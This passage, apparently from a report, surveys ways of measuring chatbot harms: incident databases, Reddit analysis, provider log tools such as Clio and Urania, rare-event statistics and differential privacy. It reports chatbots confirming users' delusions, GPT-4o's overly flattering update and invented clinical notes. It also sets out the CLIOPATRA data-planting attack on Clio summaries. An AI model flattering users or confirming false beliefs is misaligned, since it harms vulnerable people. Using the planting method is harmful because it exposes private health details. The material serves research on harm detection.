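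Dose, meaning the amount of use, is also ambiguous because heavy use can be a symptom. The same paper describes a 30-year-old who developed grandiose delusions and sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours while severely short of sleep. The messages may have worsened the delusions, but people in a manic state also sleep less and write more. A reviewer could look at use in the weeks before the first symptoms, if it is clear when those began.

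Investigators of AI harms can replay an exposure without involving the person affected, which drug reviewers can't do. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 589 conversation histories, gives these to current chatbots and compares the new replies with the originals. It finds that current models still show behaviours linked to the spirals. Although a replay can show whether another version would have answered differently, it can't show whether the user would have stayed well, because different replies would also have changed what the user wrote next.

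### Incident databases and the news

The AI Incident Database relies on people submitting cases, and its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the international news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this monitor had catalogued over 17,000 incidents. The tenfold difference reflects how the two projects collect cases and what each counts as a case.

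Five entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026 show why its counts follow the news. Two were about police officers who used a licence-plate tracking system to follow women. One was about a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and another was about a medical note-taking tool that invented drug use by a patient. The fifth was about a knife attack in Zurich in October 2024 that a student had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. The database added it around the time of the trial, almost two years after the attack. One of the police cases came from a 2022 news story.

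A rise in incident database entries can mean more harm, more journalists covering the subject, or a volunteer adding old news stories. Delusions linked to chatbot use are especially easy to miss because they involve no police report and usually no court hearing.

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for these distortions with methods that health agencies use to track epidemics. They define six phases for a type of harm: no evidence that it occurs, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. The phases are meant to guide policy. For example, monitoring might be appropriate for a rare harm, and audits for an endemic one.

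The method for assigning a phase adjusts the incident dates for reporting delays, divides the counts by a measure of how much people use the technology, and uses Google search data to remove the effect of media attention. It then uses statistical models to find lasting changes in the adjusted series.

They tested their phase rules on self-driving cars by applying them to both 75 incidents from the database and California's compulsory collision reports. The two sources agreed poorly, giving the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month.

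The researchers also studied 296 deepfake incidents between 2017 and 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular tools. The raw incident count surged in 2023, but the count adjusted for estimated use rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. This pattern persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, although bookmarks are a poor measure of how often people use a tool.

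The researchers' six-phase rules classified deepfakes as endemic and mitigated, but they overrode this and chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the risk. They conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. That seems sensible, but the paper's only example is the researchers' own reading of the car incidents, so it remains unclear whether independent panels would agree. For AI assistants, providers could at least replace the bookmarks with actual user counts.

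### Searching social media for harms

People post about many experiences that no journalist covers. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model selected 575,000 that described harms or serious worries about AI. The model summarised each post, extracted short descriptions of the problems and merged these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no list of harms in advance, so it could find ones they had not expected.

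To test the selection step, they checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. They report that 70% of the accepted posts were relevant and that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, which means it wrongly accepted 15 posts and wrongly rejected one. If 30% of all the accepted posts are wrong, about 170,000 of the 575,000 are not about AI harms.

The 97% sensitivity is probably too high. The model rejected up to nine times as many posts as it accepted, so one miss in 50 rejected posts could mean about 100,000 missed posts and a sensitivity nearer 80%. One miss is also too few for a reliable estimate. The later steps did better. About 93% of summaries were factual, and 89% of the category labels in a sample of 60 posts were correct.

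General frustration appeared in 45% of the posts, false or inaccurate answers in 16% and psychological distress in 14%. The researchers compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks and found that theirs fully covered 13 and missed three broad concerns, such as the concentration of power. They also found a harm that the expert list lacked, grief at losing an AI companion. About 8,500 posts described it, with peaks visible within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and retiring GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

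Social media posts reveal problems quickly, but the number of posts is a poor guide to what a company should do. Many of the transcripts of delusion that Moore and colleagues collected came from GPT-4o, yet a regulator who ranked events by the number of complaints might conclude that withdrawing the model did more damage than keeping it.

The total number of posts about AI harms rose throughout the 18 months, which the researchers attribute to wider use and awareness of AI and a proportional rise in the harms people describe. Part of the rise may come from their method. They chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of such posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study, which favours communities where the subject had recently become popular. Repeating the analysis with communities chosen from the first two months, or from the whole period, would show how much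 the selection affected the trend.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts made to a single community between December 2022 and November 2025. The posts came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 128 recurring themes, removed the irrelevant ones, and used a language model to label each post with the remaining themes.

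Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment to it grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards on May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers allowed the trend lines to bend only on 12 release dates, so the rise could have started some weeks earlier or later.

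They also asked whether anyone could have noticed at the time. Their monitoring method uses only posts that have already appeared, and it keeps the chance of any false alarm, across all the themes it tracks, at 10% or less, however long it runs. It raised an alarm about therapy posts on October 29, 2024. OpenAI had mentioned emotional reliance as a possible concern that August, but the earliest press story the researchers found about ChatGPT-induced psychosis dates from May 2025.

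An analyst in 2024 might not have done so well, because the researchers chose to track therapy when they already knew it had become important. The method never raised an alarm when it learned themes only from the first 16 weeks of posts, and it would have raised one later if it had tracked a broader theme of medical and psychological advice. The alarm would also have signalled a change in use, not necessarily harm, since many of the posts were favourable. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

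Posts, news stories and transcripts can show that a harm exists and what it looks like, and posts can also show when people begin to talk about it more. They can't be used to calculate how common the harm is, because nobody knows what share of harmed users speak publicly, and that share varies by subject. OpenAI researchers classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional matters. Yet in the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30% of the complaints about it on r/ChatGPT involved emotional use. Dai, Garcia and colleagues take the gap as evidence of how much this use matters to people. The gap also means that an estimate of emotional use based on those complaints would be far too high.

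### The GPT-4o update and slower harms

Public complaints were most effective in April 2025, when users objected to an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Some users also noticed worse answers to quantitative questions. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by April 29. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues stress that this happened without any formal system for collecting reports.

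The problem was sudden, widespread and easy to check. Many of the people who saw it were well enough to find it absurd. Anyone could reproduce it with a single prompt, and hundreds of users could do so within an hour.

None of these advantages helps detect a delusion that develops over a month. Brooks's delusion developed in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update and restored the earlier version. Rottenberg died more than two months before the update, and the public learned of her conversations with ChatGPT only when her mother wrote about them in August 2025.

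## Provider logs read by machines instead of people

A provider that stores conversations can search them for signs of harm without waiting for a bereaved parent to publish one. When Rottenberg died in February 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times investigation.

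Providers usually have software read the conversations and show people only totals and general descriptions, because having staff read everyone's chats would be intrusive and there are far too many to read. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio works

A Claude user might spend weeks asking about past lives and come to believe they have supernatural powers, as the London girl did. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steps Clio would follow if its random sample included this conversation.

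A small Claude model first reads the transcript and answers an analyst's questions, such as what the user is asking for. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. The model's instructions are to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. For example, a facet might be "The user asked for confirmation of their spiritual gifts." Ordinary code adds simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

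Another program then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers. Conversations about spiritual gifts should end up in the same group even if the users used different words or languages.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person's heavy use cannot form a group. For each remaining group, a larger Claude model reads 50 of its summaries and 50 similar ones from outside the group, then writes a title and a two-sentence description. A final model rates the description's privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means it could identify an individual, and Clio removes descriptions that reveal private information. The analyst sees the group's title, description and size, but no transcripts. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

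The great advantage of this method is that it can find harms nobody thought of in advance. However, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour. For example, if each group needed at least 50 conversations and the sample contained 250,000, a harm in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations would usually be too rare to form its own group. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, such a harm could occur in almost 20,000 of them.

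To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about worrying topics such as violence and conspiracy theories. The researchers think the score was lower partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples. Reviewers also checked 200 real conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate. The main mistake was to omit parts of long conversations that covered several subjects. This is a drawback for detecting delusion, because conversations that end in it tend to be long.

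About 10% of a sample of 5,000 raw conversations contained identifying information. The share fell to 1.5% after the first summaries, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4 for privacy.

The accuracy figures apply to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) notes that those tests did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, so the 94% does not measure how well Clio would recognise a user losing touch with reality.

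### Using Clio for safety work

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this mode to find a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords. It banned the accounts because their combined activity broke the rules, although no single conversation did. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unanticipated problems after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections.

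Clio can also find mistakes in other safety software. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where these ratings disagreed with Anthropic's existing classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In a group where users wanted unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations. A provider could use the same comparison to find conversations in which its assistant encourages delusions but its classifiers miss the problem.

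Because Anthropic can turn off two of the main privacy protections, users depend on its rules about when it may do so. That seems defensible for investigating serious harm, but it gives users weaker assurance than a system whose operator cannot trace the results.

### How many users show signs of distress

The best-known estimates from provider logs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users.

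| What the software looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Signs of possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

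Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. The weekly counts cannot be added together either, because someone who is ill for two months may be counted every week.

These are estimates of how many users show signs of distress, not of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some of the 560,000 would have been ill anyway, and some may have received good advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement gives no background rate for comparison.

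OpenAI calls the figures initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its software. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the users were ill.

OpenAI later reported that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These figures measure how well the model replies, so they do not update the estimates of how many users are in distress.

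### Why rare harms are hard to count

When a harm is rare, even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. The software correctly flags 90% of them, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 99% of everyone else, which is its specificity. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
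|---|---|---|---|
| Showing signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Not showing signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

The software flags 10,623 users, or 1.06%, which is 15 times the true rate. Only 630 of those flagged, about 6%, are true cases. OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct for these errors:

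true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000623 / 0.89, or 0.07%, which is correct.

The formula works only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. If she believes it is 99.1% when it is actually 99%, her estimate becomes 0.001623 / 0.891, or 0.18%, which is 2.6 times the true rate. If she believes it is 98.9%, the estimate is below zero. A mistake about sensitivity has much less effect. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 0.07% to 0.08%.

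Measuring a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless conversations that people had labelled correctly. Even then, estimates would range from below zero to 2.6 times the true rate, as in the example.

People can work more efficiently by checking a random sample of what the software flags. If they read 1,000 of the 10,623 flagged users' cases and confirmed 59, the estimated total would be about 630 true cases, with a 95% range of roughly 475 to 785. Moore and colleagues did something similar with messages their model had labelled as violent, but their transcripts came from people who had reported harm, so true cases were much more common than they would be among ordinary users.

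Checking flagged cases does not show how many cases the software missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check unflagged users too. In the example, only 1 in about 14,000 of those users is a true case, so reviewers would have to read a very large number of harmless chats to find a few. Both checks require somebody to read private text, so neither is possible on services whose logs nobody can read.

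Trends in the number of flags are also hard to interpret. If the true rate in the example doubled to 0.14%, the share of users flagged would rise by only about 6%, from 1.06% to 1.12%. With millions of users, that rise would be statistically clear, but a slight change in how people write could produce the same rise by causing slightly more false alarms, so a provider that watched only the number of flags could easily dismiss a doubling of serious cases.

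### When people review the flags

With 800 million users, the software in the example would flag about 8.5 million people a week, 8 million of them wrongly. If a provider set a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 unaffected users but caught only half of the true cases, the software would flag about 360,000 people a week, about 78% of them correctly. The provider would still need about 720 reviewers, each reading 100 cases per working day, and the software would miss 280,000 users showing signs every week.

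The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that is supposed to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may contact the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time of publication, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

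The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If only one of 16 flagged people needs help, showing all of them a crisis line does little harm, but sending the police to all their homes could do serious harm. A provider can therefore use a sensitive threshold for automatic help and a much stricter one for human intervention.

People also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. If a company already allows this, privacy doesn't seem like a decisive reason to stop a few clinicians from reading a random sample to check its harm estimates, although users should know about both practices.

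### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

OpenAI's estimates describe users' condition. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure something closer to harm by the assistant. They used Clio to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these outcomes. A conversation had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The potential was severe for value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions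 in different areas of life.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe cases of the other two types were less common, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

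Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are close but measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations and mainly concerns what Claude wrote, while OpenAI's is a share of weekly users and concerns what those users wrote.

Anthropic's overall rate also depends heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if conversations on each subject were no safer. A regulator should therefore ask for separate rates by subject.

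The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their values. One group of about 50 conversations involved people who had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held these beliefs. In another group of about 50, people regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and the group's description included the phrase "it wasn't me".

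Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But false alarms would make the rates too high. If the software wrongly labelled just 4 in 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.076%. In the validation tests, over 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of a human's, but software could meet that standard while rating every moderate conversation as severe. The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise, and 0.076% is best read as a rough indication of scale.

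The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could follow a delusion that grew within one long chat but not one that grew over three months of separate chats.

To find out how users rated these conversations, the researchers analysed a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own, often with regret.

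This is the best evidence so far that feedback buttons miss delusions. A provider that searched its thumbs-down ratings would find people who regretted messaging an ex-partner, but would tend to overlook people who were grateful to Claude for agreeing that they were being followed. Those users never saw a more sceptical answer, so the ratings do not show whether they would have preferred one.

In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But the researchers had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time, and the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. A provider could avoid this problem by calculating the share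 from ordinary conversations every week, before deleting the text, and keeping only the totals.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In all these studies, the provider chose what to measure and whether to publish the results. In 2026 Anthropic tried giving some of that choice to three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

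Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers, and the researchers never saw a conversation. The contracts let the company review the work only to protect users' privacy and confidential business information, to keep out information that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. It could not block a finding for being embarrassing. In each study, Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the group descriptions, mainly those that revealed how people had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

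The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. The Oxford group studied how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour, and METR is estimating how much time Claude saves programmers. None of the three groups set out to count harms, but a similar arrangement could let psychiatrists study delusions. They might ask different questions from those a provider would ask about its own product.

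The pilot also showed how easily such a study could go wrong. Claude answers the researchers' questions about every conversation, and a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. Anthropic's staff revise their own questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, since nobody could compare the categories with the conversations.

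Questions about harm are especially risky. If researchers ask Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. The instructions for describing groups also favour naming harmful behaviour, so help with a legal question can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers to include "nothing notable" as a possible answer, and warns that the groups cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is. It recommends using classifiers with fixed categories for counting, and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

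That advice is sound, but classifiers need checking too, as the base-rate example shows. The provider could ask a random sample of users for permission to read some of their conversations, and test every question on those first. People with the most to hide might refuse, but the test set would still resemble Claude's traffic more closely than WildChat does.

### Can the summaries leak secrets?

Before releasing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave the group descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

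In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered a more determined attacker, who adds conversations to the data to expose what one person told the assistant. They tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, using real WildChat conversations and invented medical chats. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

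The version that used Qwen models leaked the most. The attacker extracted the disease from 65% of the target chats and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, the attacker extracted it from 17% and made no mistakes. The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 other chats but only 2% among 100,000.

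The privacy auditor did not flag any of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score. Tamkin and colleagues reported that their auditor was 98% accurate, but they tested it on examples containing private details such as names, addresses and financial information. Age, gender and a few symptoms look harmless separately, even though together they can identify one person.

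When Annamalai and colleagues informed Anthropic, the company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its appendix to the pilot, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. Attackers would not know the sample dates in advance, their conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic, and staff review every description before release.

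Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already send AI services very large numbers of conversations. They think a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today.

Anthropic is probably right that the practical risk to its own users is low for now. The target's conversation also has to be in the sample, and if 250,000 conversations were sampled from 100 million, the chance of that would be 1 in 400. But this protection depends on the size of the service and the secrecy of the dates. A small companion app that copied Clio's design might analyse all of its conversations every month, which would make its users much easier to target.

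Providers can reduce the risk by having software choose from fixed labels instead of writing descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues note that OpenAI does this in its research on how people use ChatGPT, and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. They still see ways to attack such a system. Fixed labels also cannot reveal a harm nobody has thought of. Urania, a system similar to Clio, instead mathematically limits what its output can reveal about any one conversation, but its summaries are less informative.

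## Counting harms with differential privacy

Differential privacy is the mathematical limit behind Urania. An analyst adds random noise to a result before publishing it, so that readers can learn very little about whether any one person's data contributed. The noise can also hide harms, and how many depends mainly on where the analyst adds it and whether anyone knew in advance what to count.

### What the guarantee means

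Imagine two copies of a provider's logs that differ only in that one contains a conversation of the London girl's. Because of the noise, an analysis could produce many different results from either copy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. An analysis M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and every set of possible results E:

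Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 22,000 when ε is 10. Analysts set δ very low, such as 1 in 100 million, because it is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose a classmate thinks there is a 1% chance that the girl's conversation is in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, reading the results can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%, whatever else the classmate knows about her. If ε is 10, the estimate could rise above 99%.

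The guarantee covers only what the analyst publishes. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not address the risks of collecting conversations in one place, so a provider that publishes statistics with a strong privacy guarantee can still leak its logs.

### Noise on each device or on the total

Suppose 10 million people use an assistant, and software marks each person yes or no for signs of a certain harm. The analyst wants to count the yes answers under differential privacy with ε set to 1.

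In the local approach, each person's device adds noise before sending anything. The simplest method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. The device sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 73%, and the opposite answer the other 27% of the time. A yes from one phone therefore reveals little, since more than a quarter of unaffected users also send one. The analyst knows these odds and can correct for them:

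estimated rate = (share of yes answers − 0.269) / 0.462

If 0.07% of users are affected, which is OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania, there are 7,000 true cases. The analyst would receive about 2,692,600 yes answers, compared with 2,689,400 if nobody were affected. The standard error of that total is about 1,400, so the extra 3,200 answers are barely distinguishable from random variation. The estimated rate has a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.13%.

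Rarer harms can't be detected this way, because measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 at three standard errors would require about 83 billion users, ten times the world's population.

In the central approach, a trusted party collects the true answers and adds noise once, to the total. One person can change the total by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference of 1. The noise is usually drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 1.4 cases here. The published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, so a harm that affects 100 of the 10 million users, again 1 in 100,000, is easy to detect.

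The table gives the standard error of the count, in people, for both approaches.

| ε | How often a device sends the true answer | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 31,600 | 14 |
| 1 | 73% | 3,030 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 260 | 0.3 |

Local noise makes sense when users don't trust anyone with their answers. For ordinary consumer accounts, the provider already has the conversations, so central noise requires no extra trust and is much better. Elsewhere, trusted execution environments and secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to reveal only a total, can reduce the trust needed.

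With central noise, the classifier causes far more error than the privacy noise does. For the classifier in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, misjudging the specificity by 0.1 percentage points would shift the corrected estimate by about 11,000 cases, thousands of times more than the privacy noise would. Privacy is therefore a weak excuse for withholding one count of a known harm. A provider could more reasonably say that its classifier was not accurate enough.

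### The minimum count for a new kind of harm

The calculation so far assumes that the harm was listed before the analysis began. The analyst publishes a noisy count for every listed harm, even if the true count is zero, so a harm's appearance in the results doesn't reveal whether it occurred.

If software makes up categories from the conversations, the name of a category can itself be a leak. A category called "believes a chatbot is passing on messages from her ancestors" shows that somebody had such a conversation, however much noise the analyst adds to the number beside it. The usual solution is to publish a new category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold, which is high enough that a category with one person in it almost never appears. If each person belongs to at most one category and the noise is Laplace, the threshold is:

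1 + ln(1 / (2δ)) / ε

With ε at 1 and δ at 10⁻⁸, the threshold is 18.7, or about 19 people. A new harm with 10 cases has less than 1 chance in 10,000 of appearing, while one with 25 cases almost certainly will. A single harm that was already on the list would stand out with about five cases, because noise alone pushes a count of zero above 5 less than 1% of the time.

A threshold of 19 cases is low for a service with millions of users, but people have discovered past harms from fewer. The 15 reports of bowel obstruction that led the CDC to advise postponing RotaShield would almost certainly have stayed below it. Cases must also share a label to be counted together. If software divides 30 similar delusions equally among three labels, none of the three categories is likely to appear.

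The threshold rises if one conversation can add to several categories. With the same ε and δ, Liu and colleagues' version of the rule requires a noisy count above 18 if each conversation supplies one keyword and above 89 if each supplies five.

### How the privacy budget runs out

Each published result reveals a little more about the people in the data, and the values of ε add up. Analysts therefore cap the total, which they call a privacy budget. A provider that publishes one count a week with ε at 1 reaches a total of 52 after a year, which guarantees almost no privacy to someone whose data was in every count.

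To keep the year's total ε at 1, the provider would have to give each weekly count an ε of 1/52, which would raise the standard error from 1.4 to about 74 cases. If it counted 20 harms every week, the standard error of each count would be about 1,470. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, a δ of 10⁻⁸ and more careful accounting, the error would be about 200, because it would grow with the square root of the number of counts instead of in proportion to it. The counts would then be accurate enough to follow a harm with 7,000 cases a week but not one with 100.

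Publishing counts for groups that don't overlap, such as six age bands, uses the same total ε as publishing a single count, because each person affects only one group's count. However, each count has its own noise. If 100 cases are spread over 600 combinations of age, sex and country, most combinations have no cases and the rest usually have one, which noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 will hide. Adding up all 600 noisy counts gives a total with a standard error of about 35. Publishing separate breakdowns by age, model version and country uses three times the ε of publishing one, because each person is counted in all three.

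A regulator should have a say in how a provider uses its privacy budget. If the provider has used most of it on market research, it could refuse a later question about suicidal users by saying that answering would exceed the budget.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

The definition refers to adding or removing one record, and an analyst can choose what counts as a record. In Urania, a record is one conversation. Suppose the London girl had one conversation a day for 90 days. If ε is 1 for each conversation, removing all of them could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^90. That bound is too weak to guarantee her privacy, although her secrets would not necessarily leak.

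The provider can protect her as a person by counting each user once, as a yes if any of their conversations showed signs of the harm. The noise stays at 1.4. Alternatively, the provider can use at most five conversations from each user, which raises the noise to about 7. Counting each user once is also better for detecting slow harms, because the software can judge three months of chats together. But it requires the provider to link each user's conversations, which is possible with ordinary accounts but not under zero data retention.

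Liu and colleagues leave this stronger protection to future work. It seems achievable, since conference slides published by USENIX describe a Google system that discovers new labels with an ε of 1 for each user. When a provider announces a value of ε, a regulator should ask whether it applies to a conversation or a person, and over what period. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance on assessing such claims.

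### How Urania works

Google researchers developed Urania to produce descriptions like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. Like Clio, it summarises each conversation and groups similar summaries, but it adds noise when it finds the centres of the groups, so that no single conversation has much influence on where they are. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, but never publishes the assignments.

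Urania next counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and skips any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

Finally, a language model writes a title and description from those keywords alone. Unlike Clio's model, it never reads summaries of individual conversations, and the keyword counts are already private, so its output can't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also holds if a malicious user manipulates the model that picks the keywords, because one conversation can still add at most five words from the list.

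The total ε is the sum of the values for the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. The clusters don't overlap, so counting keywords in thousands of clusters adds no more to ε than counting them in one. If the keyword list comes from the private conversations, making it also adds to the total.

### How much Urania misses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They compared it with a simplified version of Clio without formal privacy guarantees, and measured what share of that version's topics Urania also found. The total ε in the table includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

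| Their name for the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% |
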